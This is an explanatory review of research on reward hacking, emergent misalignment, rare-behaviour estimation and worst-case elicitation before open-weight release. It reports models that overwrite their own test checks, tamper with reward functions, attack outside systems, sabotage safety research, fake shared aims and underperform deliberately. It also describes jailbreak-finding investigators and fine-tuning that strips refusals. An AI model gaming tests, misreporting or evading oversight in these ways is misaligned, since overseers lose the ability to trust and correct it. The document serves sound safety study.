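*Steering RL Training* describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let it replace the function that tested its answers. The instructions named the function but didn't point out the flaw. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers were wrong and passed only its own tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. The rate stayed close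 to zero in a model trained on the same problems without the flaw, so the flaw caused the change, not reward training in general.

At a rate of 0.09%, the model tries to cheat in about one answer in 1,100. If each training step uses 256 answers, this happens about once every four steps, often enough to learn from. A correct answer earned the same reward as a successful hack, so the hack's advantage was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve. With GRPO, a hack that is the only success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9. If 12 other answers in the group are correct, the same hack gets only about +0.5. Hard problems can therefore teach a model to cheat even when the reward doesn't favour cheating over honest success.

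### Where rewards alone were not enough

The non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking in larger models from the same Qwen family and largely failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw, each with a disguised hint in the problem description. The group mainly trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of flaws and the training settings, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback on its first attempt.

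The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the measured rate of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this rate overstated the hacking, because some of the flawed tests were incomplete and passed honest attempts that contained mistakes.

The models learned to hack when EleutherAI told them to look for exploits, but the group considered this too unlike how developers would plausibly train a coding model. Instead, it used supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested the models on 13 other kinds.

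| Exploits found after fine-tuning | When asked to look for them | When not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were about equally able to find exploits (first column), but GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, used them without being asked at least five times as often as Qwen (second column). Someone who measured only ability would have judged the models equally risky, and measuring only unprompted use might have suggested that Qwen lacked the skill. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at finding exploits that they could already find when asked, with a few exceptions, including one kind of exploit that both models found only after fine-tuning.

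EleutherAI suspects that learning to hack one problem doesn't make Qwen models much more likely to hack others. That would also explain why the smaller Qwen model in *Steering RL Training* learned so quickly, since it could use the same trick on every problem and each success made hacking more likely on all the others. With 26 kinds of flaw and little transfer between them, each kind gets only a small share of the successes. The failure is therefore evidence about a particular combination of model and problems, and doesn't show that Qwen models resist learning to cheat.

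In a follow-up, EleutherAI studied how hacking develops in GPT-OSS by testing the model at several points during supervised fine-tuning on exploits. Early on, most successful exploits seemed accidental. At one early point, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the model had apparently written exploitative code while trying to solve the problem. Later, the reasoning lacked such words in only 16.7% of 192 exploits. A few successful hacks in an untrained model may therefore be accidental and don't show that it was inclined to cheat, though a reward would still reinforce them.

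### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

Denison and colleagues asked whether small acts of cheating lead to larger ones. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether cheating at programming leads to misconduct unrelated to programming. They used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process and told the models about the loopholes beforehand, either in their instructions or by training them on synthetic documents that described the loopholes. After learning to exploit the loopholes, the models also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

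Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its model to discover the loopholes without such help. The 2025 study is therefore good evidence about what happens after a model learns to hack, but weaker evidence about how likely a model is to start hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers described the loopholes to four models and told them not to use them, but reward training taught all four to use them anyway in most runs. When the researchers instead supplied the information through synthetic documents, the models learned about the loopholes but mostly became no more likely to use them. Reward training then taught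 two Olmo models to exploit the loopholes, but two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to do so, even though they knew about them.

The broader effects were inconsistent. The Olmo models that had learned from documents had average misconduct rates of about 6% to 13% across several tests. Much of this came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing, which one model did 65% of the time. Some models had already become worse after reading the documents, before any reward training, so comparing them with the original model would have exaggerated the effect of the rewards. Golechha and colleagues avoided this by comparing them with models trained in the same way but with the loopholes closed.

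Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and described some ways to cheat. Runs that learned to cheat also scored higher on a combined measure of misconduct in simulated scenarios, while runs that never learned to cheat did not. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that never learned to.

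This suggests that the broader effect depends partly on how the model interprets the cheating. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to disregard what people want, which is less likely if it has permission to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. After reward training, however, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 126 chance of every run with them scoring higher than every run without them. Some of the difference existed before the reward training, mainly on one test, but the result held when the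 researchers excluded that test. A model's statements about cheating are therefore poor evidence of how it will behave after further training.

Yudelson and Ivanov obtained nearly the opposite result with GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They never told the models about the loopholes, but introduced the training environments in stages to help them explore. Both models found the first loopholes fairly easily and went on to hack often, including in some environments they had not trained on. Yet the researchers found essentially no misconduct beyond reward hacking. They also found none when they ordered the models during training never to hack, even though the models then had to disobey an explicit instruction to earn the reward.

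Supervised fine-tuning could produce emergent misalignment in both models, so they weren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the synthetic documents in earlier studies may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Their own models seem to have learned a collection of tricks instead. In a new environment, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In one test, they rarely looked for the file that determined their reward, but exploited it the few times they found it. The low rate of exploitation came from a lack of searching, so a prompt or a little training that encouraged more exploration might raise it quickly. The researchers also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak to produce anything broader.

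Anthropic has since trained a much larger model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 real training environments that the company knew were hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function, the final step in Denison and colleagues' sequence. In simulated security tests, it also attacked outside computer systems to steal the answers. The version it was trained from never made such unauthorised attacks. That comparison shows that the tendency appeared during training, but unlike the control without the flaw used for Qwen3-4B, it can't by itself separate the effect of the loopholes from that of more reward training.

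Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that its answer would be graded and making the grader visible. The model was able to give this help all along, but how likely it was to do so depended on whether it expected a score. This fits Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that their models misbehaved only when there was a reward they could at least guess at, although Hacker-Opus went much further to get it. An audit of only ordinary conversations would miss this tendency, however many it included.

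## Finding and counting rare behaviours without retraining the model

When researchers train a model to bring out a behaviour, as Anthropic did with Hacker-Opus, they have to ask how much of the behaviour came from the training. They can avoid this question by leaving the model unchanged and varying only its inputs, or which of its possible outputs they examine. Any behaviour they find is then one the model already had, at least in response to those inputs, and they can also estimate how often the unchanged model produces it.

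Estimating how often rare behaviours occur matters because people use language models so much. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would occur about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 10,000 answers would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

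### A model trained to write prompts

One way to find rare behaviours is to train a second model, called an investigator, to write prompts that bring them out. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues trained investigators to elicit behaviours such as hallucinations and harmful responses from a target model. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained investigators by reinforcement learning. The investigator reads a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a third model scores how well the answer fits the description. That score is the investigator's reward, and the target stays unchanged throughout training.

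According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained its investigators to write realistic prompts for several open models (Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3). The investigators found previously unknown harmful behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

An investigator rewarded only when the behaviour occurs may rarely get a reward to learn from, like a pigeon rewarded only when it bowls. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour in one answer in 1,000, and another in one in 100,000. The first is a much better starting point, but if the target answers each prompt only once, both will almost certainly score zero. Having a judge score the answers out of 100 doesn't help if the target always refuses, because every refusal gets the same score.

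### The propensity bound

Transluce's solution was the propensity bound (PRBO), which can distinguish these two prompts even if the target never shows the behaviour during training. A proposal model that shows the behaviour readily, such as a modified copy of the target, answers the investigator's prompt. The software then calculates how likely the original target was to give the same answer, without the target having to generate it.

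A simplified version of the bound treats the behaviour as either present or absent. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target writes the answer y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal model does. Suppose that the proposal model always shows the behaviour. The target's rate P is the sum of p(y) over all answers that show the behaviour, so it is at least the sum over those that the proposal model can write. Multiplying and dividing each term of that smaller sum by q(y) turns it into an average over the proposal model's answers:

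P ≥ average of p(y)/q(y)

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log P ≥ average of [log p(y) − log q(y)]

The right-hand side is the reward. If only a share h of the proposal model's answers show the behaviour, the reward is the average over those answers plus log h. Transluce's version also accounts for how strongly an answer shows the behaviour.

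In the example, under the first prompt, the target might typically be 1/2,000 as likely as the proposal model to produce the proposal model's answers, and under the second, 1/500,000 as likely. The rewards are then about −7.6 and −13.1, so training favours the first prompt.

The bound can be far below the true rate. Suppose the target shows the behaviour through just two answers, one with a probability of 10% and the other 0.01%, and the proposal model gives each half the time. The true rate is 10.01%, but the bound is about 0.6%. The gap between log P and the bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal model's answers from the answers the target gives when it shows the behaviour. The best proposal model therefore shows the behaviour more often than the target, but through the same answers in the same proportions.

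In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the bound with two alternatives on requests that the target models normally refuse. The first rewarded the investigator directly for success against the original target. The second, a curriculum, trained the investigator first on a copy of the target altered so that it rarely refused, then on copies with less and less of the alteration, and finally on the original. The curriculum applies shaping to the investigator rather than the target. They trained each investigator on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others.

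| Average success on new behaviours | Direct reward | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The results were very different when they trained a separate investigator for each of the hardest behaviours. PRBO's average success rate rounded to zero in 11 of 12 cases, while the curriculum did better in all 12, with rates from under 1% to 61%. The PRBO investigators often refused to write the prompts, and removing these refusals beforehand helped in only one of three runs on one behaviour. Training on several behaviours together may work better because the investigator can learn from the easier ones first. A failed search may reflect the investigator's limits more than the target's.

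### What a found prompt shows

The investigator has learned to look for the prompts that work best, so a successful prompt doesn't show how often the target behaves this way in ordinary use. If a prompt works half the time but only one user in 10 million writes anything like it, prompts of that kind produce the behaviour for one user in 20 million.

The behaviour may also come from the prompt. A model that insults a user after reading a script full of insults may only be continuing the script. An auditor can check this by removing or changing parts of the prompt one at a time. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's methods, describes preliminary work on varying features of the scenarios that the investigators found and measuring how the behaviour changes.

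*BLOOM-WILT* describes a search that needs no training. An auditing model revises its approach to the conversation based on the scores of earlier attempts. To sample the target's answers, the method compares the target's ordinary word probabilities with its probabilities when a prompt asks for the behaviour. If several continuations are equally probable ordinarily, it first tries the ones that such a prompt makes more likely. Across four target models and eight behaviours, the method outperformed the baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations, and its answers were at least as probable for the target as the baseline's. It also overturned the earlier ranking of the models by safety, so some models had probably looked safer only because the weaker search missed their failures.

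Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of behaviour found by such searches, ranging from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. A developer also needs to know how common each pattern is to decide which ones matter most.

### Correcting for a biased search

Importance sampling can estimate a behaviour's original rate from a search that deliberately favours it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a certain word, and the target misbehaves in reply to 1% of those prompts and never otherwise, so its true rate of misbehaviour is one in a million. An auditor puts the word into half of 10,000 test prompts and sees about 50 cases of misbehaviour. Prompts with the word are now 5,000 times as common as in ordinary use, so each case counts as 1/5,000 of a case. The estimate is 50/5,000 cases in 10,000 prompts, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 14%.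 Plain sampling would need about 50 million prompts for the same precision.

In general, if p(x) is the ordinary probability of a prompt x and q(x) its probability in the search, then

P = average over the search of [p(x)/q(x) × 1 if the behaviour occurs, 0 if it doesn't]

This resembles the first step in deriving the PRBO, except that importance sampling keeps the average instead of taking logarithms, so it estimates the rate rather than bounding it.

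The estimate is correct on average as long as the search can reach every prompt that triggers the behaviour, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the target also misbehaves on one in a million of the prompts that lack the word, for an unrelated reason. The true rate is then about two in a million. Only 5,000 of the test prompts lack the word, so the auditor has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the second kind of failure. In the other 99.5% of tests, the estimate stays near one in a million and its apparent error near 14%. If the second kind of failure does turn up, that single case raises the estimate to about 200 in a million.

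Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on behaviours whose true rates they could measure. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as strings of English words or snippets of Python code. Each behaviour was the model choosing a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. They ran over four billion samples for each model and source, then picked fragments that the model chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times.

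Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs, plain sampling has about a 0.07% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in 100 million runs. One of Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods made helpful fragments more common at each position in the text separately. The other changed the text one fragment at a time and tended to keep changes that brought the model closer to the target output. Both did better than plain sampling. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of words.

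Both methods have to find some text that triggers the behaviour, but a behaviour's probability can sometimes be estimated even when finding such text is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can practically find an input that gives a particular result, but treating the output as random gives that result an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

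They tried a similar idea on their language models. They split the model's internal state for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. The method also did better than plain sampling, though worse than importance sampling. The study's main limitation is that each behaviour was a single word fragment, whereas the behaviours that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

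### How faithful the samples are

Good estimates require a sampler that produces the behaviour often and in the same forms as the original model. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how efficiently researchers can get such a sampler. They drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from a small Qwen model, and labelled them for seven simple behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Because they had so many examples from the original model, they could measure how closely each sampler matched them.

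No method was accurate without many uses of the model. Methods that relied on writing special instructions for the model or steering its internal state hardly improved after about 100,000 uses. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving, and caught up with those methods after about a million uses. But this requires finding the examples first, and if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, collecting 100 examples takes about ten million answers. None of the training methods from earlier research was more efficient than this simple fine-tuning.

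In one comparison, the answers from a fine-tuned copy had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.3 from the genuine ones, after 3.7 million uses of the model. Instructions chosen with 19,000 uses gave a divergence of 25.2. A PRBO calculated from these samplers would be too low by a factor of about 74 (e^4.3) for the fine-tuned copy and about 90 billion (e^25.2) for the instructions. It could still rank prompts well if the error were similar for all of them, but it would be useless for estimating the rate.

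### Splitting a small probability into stages

Another method, splitting, moves towards the behaviour in stages and estimates the probability of each stage, so it doesn't need a sampler that goes straight to the behaviour.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model gives extremely long answers. The auditor draws 1,000 random prompts, finds the answer length that only 10% of them exceed, and keeps those 100 prompts. Small random changes to them produce new prompts, and the auditor keeps a change only if the answer stays above the threshold. Done properly, this gives 1,000 samples from the prompts that pass the first threshold, in their original proportions. The auditor then sets a second threshold that 10% of these exceed, and so on. If reaching the target length takes six stages, its probability is

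P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million

For independent samples, the squared relative error in estimating a probability p from N samples is (1 − p)/(pN). At each stage this is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the errors in the six stages are independent, their squares add up to about 0.054, so the relative error of the final estimate is about 23%. The auditor has used 6,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would need about 1,000,000/0.054, or nearly 19 million, to reach the same accuracy. The 23% figure is a best case, because in practice each stage's samples descend from the same few survivors and resemble one another.

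Splitting looks a lot like shaping. Its threshold rises in the same way as a percentile schedule that rewards 10% of responses, and Greenblatt and colleagues also kept the best tenth of a model's answers in each round of expert iteration. But they then trained the model on those answers, so the next round came from a changed model. In splitting, the selected samples only determine where the auditor looks next, and the model would still answer any given prompt as it did before. Shaping raised the success rate in the six-step example from one in a million to about 53%, whereas splitting would have measured the original rate without changing it.

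Splitting shares one of shaping's main weaknesses, because the auditor needs a score that rises on the way to the behaviour. Length is an ideal score for long answers, but Xun and colleagues point out that many behaviours have no such score. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. A plausible score can also mislead the auditor. The very longest answers might come from prompts that usually get short ones but occasionally send the model into an endless loop after a small change in wording. The first threshold may then discard every prompt that could have led the auditor to those answers.

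### Growing the promising answers

Liu and colleagues apply a related method, weighted ensembles, to a single prompt. They start many answers at once and pause them at set points. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to lead to the behaviour, then copy some from the promising groups and drop some from the others. Each unfinished answer carries a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that each group's total stays the same.

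Suppose the method starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, two of them look as if they might turn abusive. The method replaces the 100 answers with 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. The first 50 split the original two's combined weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. The other 50 split the remaining 0.98, so each has a weight of 0.0196. If five of the first 50 end in abuse and none of the others do, the estimated rate of abuse is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

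A poor choice of groups makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose an unfinished answer has weight w in a group with total weight W. The method draws n copies from the group, picking that answer with probability w/W each time, and gives each copy a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of the answer's copies is therefore n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w, its original weight.

All the text comes from the unmodified model, so researchers can reuse the finished answers if they later change their definition of the behaviour. A sampler built for the old definition may rarely produce what the new one covers. Liu and colleagues group the unfinished answers using the model's internal state, which can indicate well before an answer is finished whether it will be unsafe. They report better estimates than plain sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models. However, the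 50 promising copies in the example all come from two beginnings, so they give less information than 50 separate answers. If the only route to abuse starts with an unusual opening that none of the 100 answers used, the estimate will be zero.

### When the estimate is zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest behaviours because the search never finds a text that triggers them. A zero is also awkward to score. Wu and Hilton had used a measure called Itakura–Saito loss,

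loss = r − ln r − 1

where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low loses 6.7 points and one ten times too high loses 1.4, but an estimate of zero makes r infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting every method's estimates to fit the true rates. An auditor who doesn't know the true rate can't do that, so their results are somewhat optimistic about how the methods would perform in practice.

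Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also applied splitting to the internal states of Wu and Hilton's small models, which avoided having to search for text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination of internal states on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. It overestimates because it treats the two parts of the internal state as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

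The better method therefore depends on the purpose. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer an estimate that is usually too high, while someone deciding which of many minor faults to fix first needs one that is accurate on average. The newer method uses an approximate description of the model's usual internal states, and any error in that description carries over to the estimate.

### Models that outsiders can only query

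Most of these methods need access to a model's internal workings or word probabilities, which companies often keep private. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a form of splitting that needs only the model's answers. They use a separate open model to convert random numbers into prompts. A small change in the random numbers gives a related prompt, so they can move towards more extreme behaviour in stages while tracking the probability.

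The researchers measured how often models write excessively long answers or repeat themselves. Both behaviours use up developers' computing time and can be measured on a natural scale. They tested ten open models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only. They found each behaviour in every model they tested for it, and estimated some of the probabilities from as few as 200 answers.

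So few samples can't measure a very small probability precisely. Even in the ideal case, splitting with two stages of 100 samples each would estimate a rate of 1% with a relative error of about 42%, compared with about 70% for 200 plain samples. Splitting helps more as the behaviour gets rarer, but it also needs more stages and more samples in total.

A more basic limitation is that the rates apply to prompts made from random numbers, which real users would hardly ever write. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in deployment. Generating the prompts with a different open model changed the rates substantially. The rates are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts, although different prompts might change the ranking.

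### From a test to millions of users

According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation tries to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in realistic conversations, but becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to extend such measurements to larger numbers of users by extrapolating from the most extreme results. They warned that severe behaviours too rare to stand out in testing may matter at the volume of real use.

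For example, a developer might calculate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer to each test prompt. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among the first 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among the first 1,000, and one in 10,000 among the first 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts has raised the maximum tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of ten million prompts will produce the harmful answer about one time in ten. The developer can extrapolate this from 10,000 prompts without seeing the model give the answer.

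The pattern can't continue past 100 million prompts, where the predicted probability reaches 100%. It could also break down earlier, either because the highest probabilities level off or because the ten million prompts include a kind that was missing from the first 10,000 and triggers the behaviour much more reliably.

People may also use the model differently after its release. Wu and Hilton note that an attacker can choose the inputs that were rare in testing. If one conversation in ten million contains a phrase that makes a model misbehave half the time, the measured rate of misbehaviour is one in 20 million. Once the phrase spreads online and appears in one conversation in 1,000, the rate rises to one in 2,000, although the model hasn't changed.

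A model might also behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Wu and Hilton suggest measuring such a model on a very wide range of inputs, including some that it could mistake for real use, and estimating the probability that any of them leads to a catastrophe. At least a small fraction of the inputs has to contain the feature that matters, which for Hacker-Opus was a visible grader.

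## Fine-tuning a model for the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, the parameters set by training, a developer needs to measure more than how often the unchanged model misbehaves, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. The developer can't withdraw the model or add safeguards afterwards. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 before releasing GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to estimate, before release, how dangerous other people could make the larger model.

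Developers of earlier open models estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version. They instead fine-tuned the model as a determined attacker might, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and tested the result. They did not release the fine-tuned versions.

### What OpenAI trained and tested

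The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training combined specialist data with practice at using a web browser. The cybersecurity training gave the model a computer terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

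Removing refusals mattered because a refusal is scored as a failure, so a low score can reflect a model's propensity to refuse rather than a limit on its capability. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline.

The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks a third risk, that a model could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this out because they thought the model was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

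The framework calls a model's capability "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. The researchers mainly compared GPT-OSS with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. In biology, they also compared it with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

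| Tests | Fine-tuned GPT-OSS against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Generally the best, but close to a rival on three |
| Biology, four outside tests | About equal on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional security challenges | About 3 points behind | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks, unaided | Both 0% | Not compared |

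The non-profit SecureBio helped run the outside tests. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of attempts. The small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or dropping a promising approach too early.

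OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. It also concludes that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to the decision to release GPT-OSS.

The comparison with open models is uneven because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models. This probably exaggerates GPT-OSS's lead, which strengthens the claim that the release added little. But small increases can add up over many releases. If each of ten releases beats the best existing open model by two points, the tenth will be 20 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

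### From a failed attempt to a safe release

OpenAI's argument is that its researchers trained the model hard and it stayed below the threshold, so other people won't get it above the threshold either. The measurement alone establishes only that

score OpenAI reached ≤ best score anyone could reach

Suppose the threshold on some test is 80 points and the fine-tuned model scores 60. The best possible score is then at least 60, apart from luck and errors in the test. To conclude that the best possible score is below 80, OpenAI also has to show that nobody else could gain another 20 points.

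A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if such attempts often miss abilities that are there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance beforehand that attackers could get a model past the threshold. If the developer's training would reveal this in 80% of the cases where it was true, a failure lowers the chance to about 5%, but if it would do so in only 30% of them, the chance is still about 15%.

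Trying several methods helps less if they share a weakness. If three methods each miss a capability 20% of the time and their misses are independent, all three will miss it in fewer than 1% of cases. But if they use the same small set of training problems, one gap in those problems could make them all miss. Besides reinforcement learning, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions and had it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points in cybersecurity, but the methods shared much of their data and equipment.

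*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when this kind of argument works. It separates two purposes of elicitation. The first is to put an upper bound on what people could achieve by modifying or prompting a model, and the second is to do the same for what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. In both cases, the developer replaces the person or model it is worried about with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. OpenAI's study mainly served the first purpose, with its own researchers standing in for attackers.

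The argument holds only if OpenAI's researchers had at least as much computing power, data and skill as the attackers. The rewards must also have tracked the harmful ability, the model must have earned them often enough to learn, and the test tasks must have resembled the real ones. The argument also fails if someone finds a much better method soon after the release.

### Whether OpenAI tried hard enough

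OpenAI used the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models, and few criminal groups could match its staff. The assumed budget of $1 million is also large. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, it buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train the larger GPT-OSS model. The premise is weaker for data, because Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. They also note that more elaborate tools might have raised the scores.

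A developer has to consider the best version of its model that anyone might publish, whatever their motives, so the most skilled attacker may not be the right person to imitate. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and pointed out that the study did not cover better-resourced groups. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone with little money or skill could then use.

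Developers' general policies can leave the same gap. In its policy, one developer promises to match its elicitation efforts to the resources of likely attackers, and mentions fine-tuning as a method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, rated this commitment at 75% because the policy doesn't specify what resources it assumes or how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

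The model never succeeded at the simulated network attacks, so reward training had no successes to reinforce. The researchers instead trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which were easier. As with Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, the model may have failed to improve at the network attacks partly because of the problems it practised on.

A score of 0% is also hard to interpret without the sample size. OpenAI ran 30 attempts at each of five network exercises, and all of them failed. A model with a 5% success rate would still fail all 30 attempts at an exercise about 21% of the time. By the rule of three, the 150 failures together give a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the average success rate.

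The failure of imitation is more informative. Password-locked models often recovered a hidden skill from a single demonstration, whereas training GPT-OSS on a stronger model's successful solutions helped little. This makes it less likely that GPT-OSS had a complete hidden skill, although the demonstrations covered easier challenges than the final test. Much longer training might still build the skill. A worst-case estimate has to cover both abilities that training creates and those it reveals, because an attacker could use either.

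Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models deliberately trained to underperform can keep reward training from recovering a skill.

Repeated attempts are another way to get more from a model. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many it would take to solve 75% of the professional security challenges, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α = 1, the attempts are independent and this is the usual formula for pass@k. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to ten independent ones. The estimate from the fitted curve was 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think this might be feasible for a well-resourced group working offline but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

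The estimate depends on the formula, which always approaches 100% as k grows. But if the model could never solve 30% of the challenges, no number of attempts would bring it to 75%. Majority voting, which the researchers tried in biology, selects the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that the model gives less often than a particular wrong one.

### Whether the tests measured the danger

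Developers can't test a model by rewarding it for causing real harm, so OpenAI rewarded performance on related tasks. Redwood Research points out that training then brings out an ability only if using it earns more reward. If a grader can't tell an excellent answer from a competent one, training won't push the model towards the excellent one. Training a model to imitate people can also fail to bring out an ability, because the model's best method may differ from a human's. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

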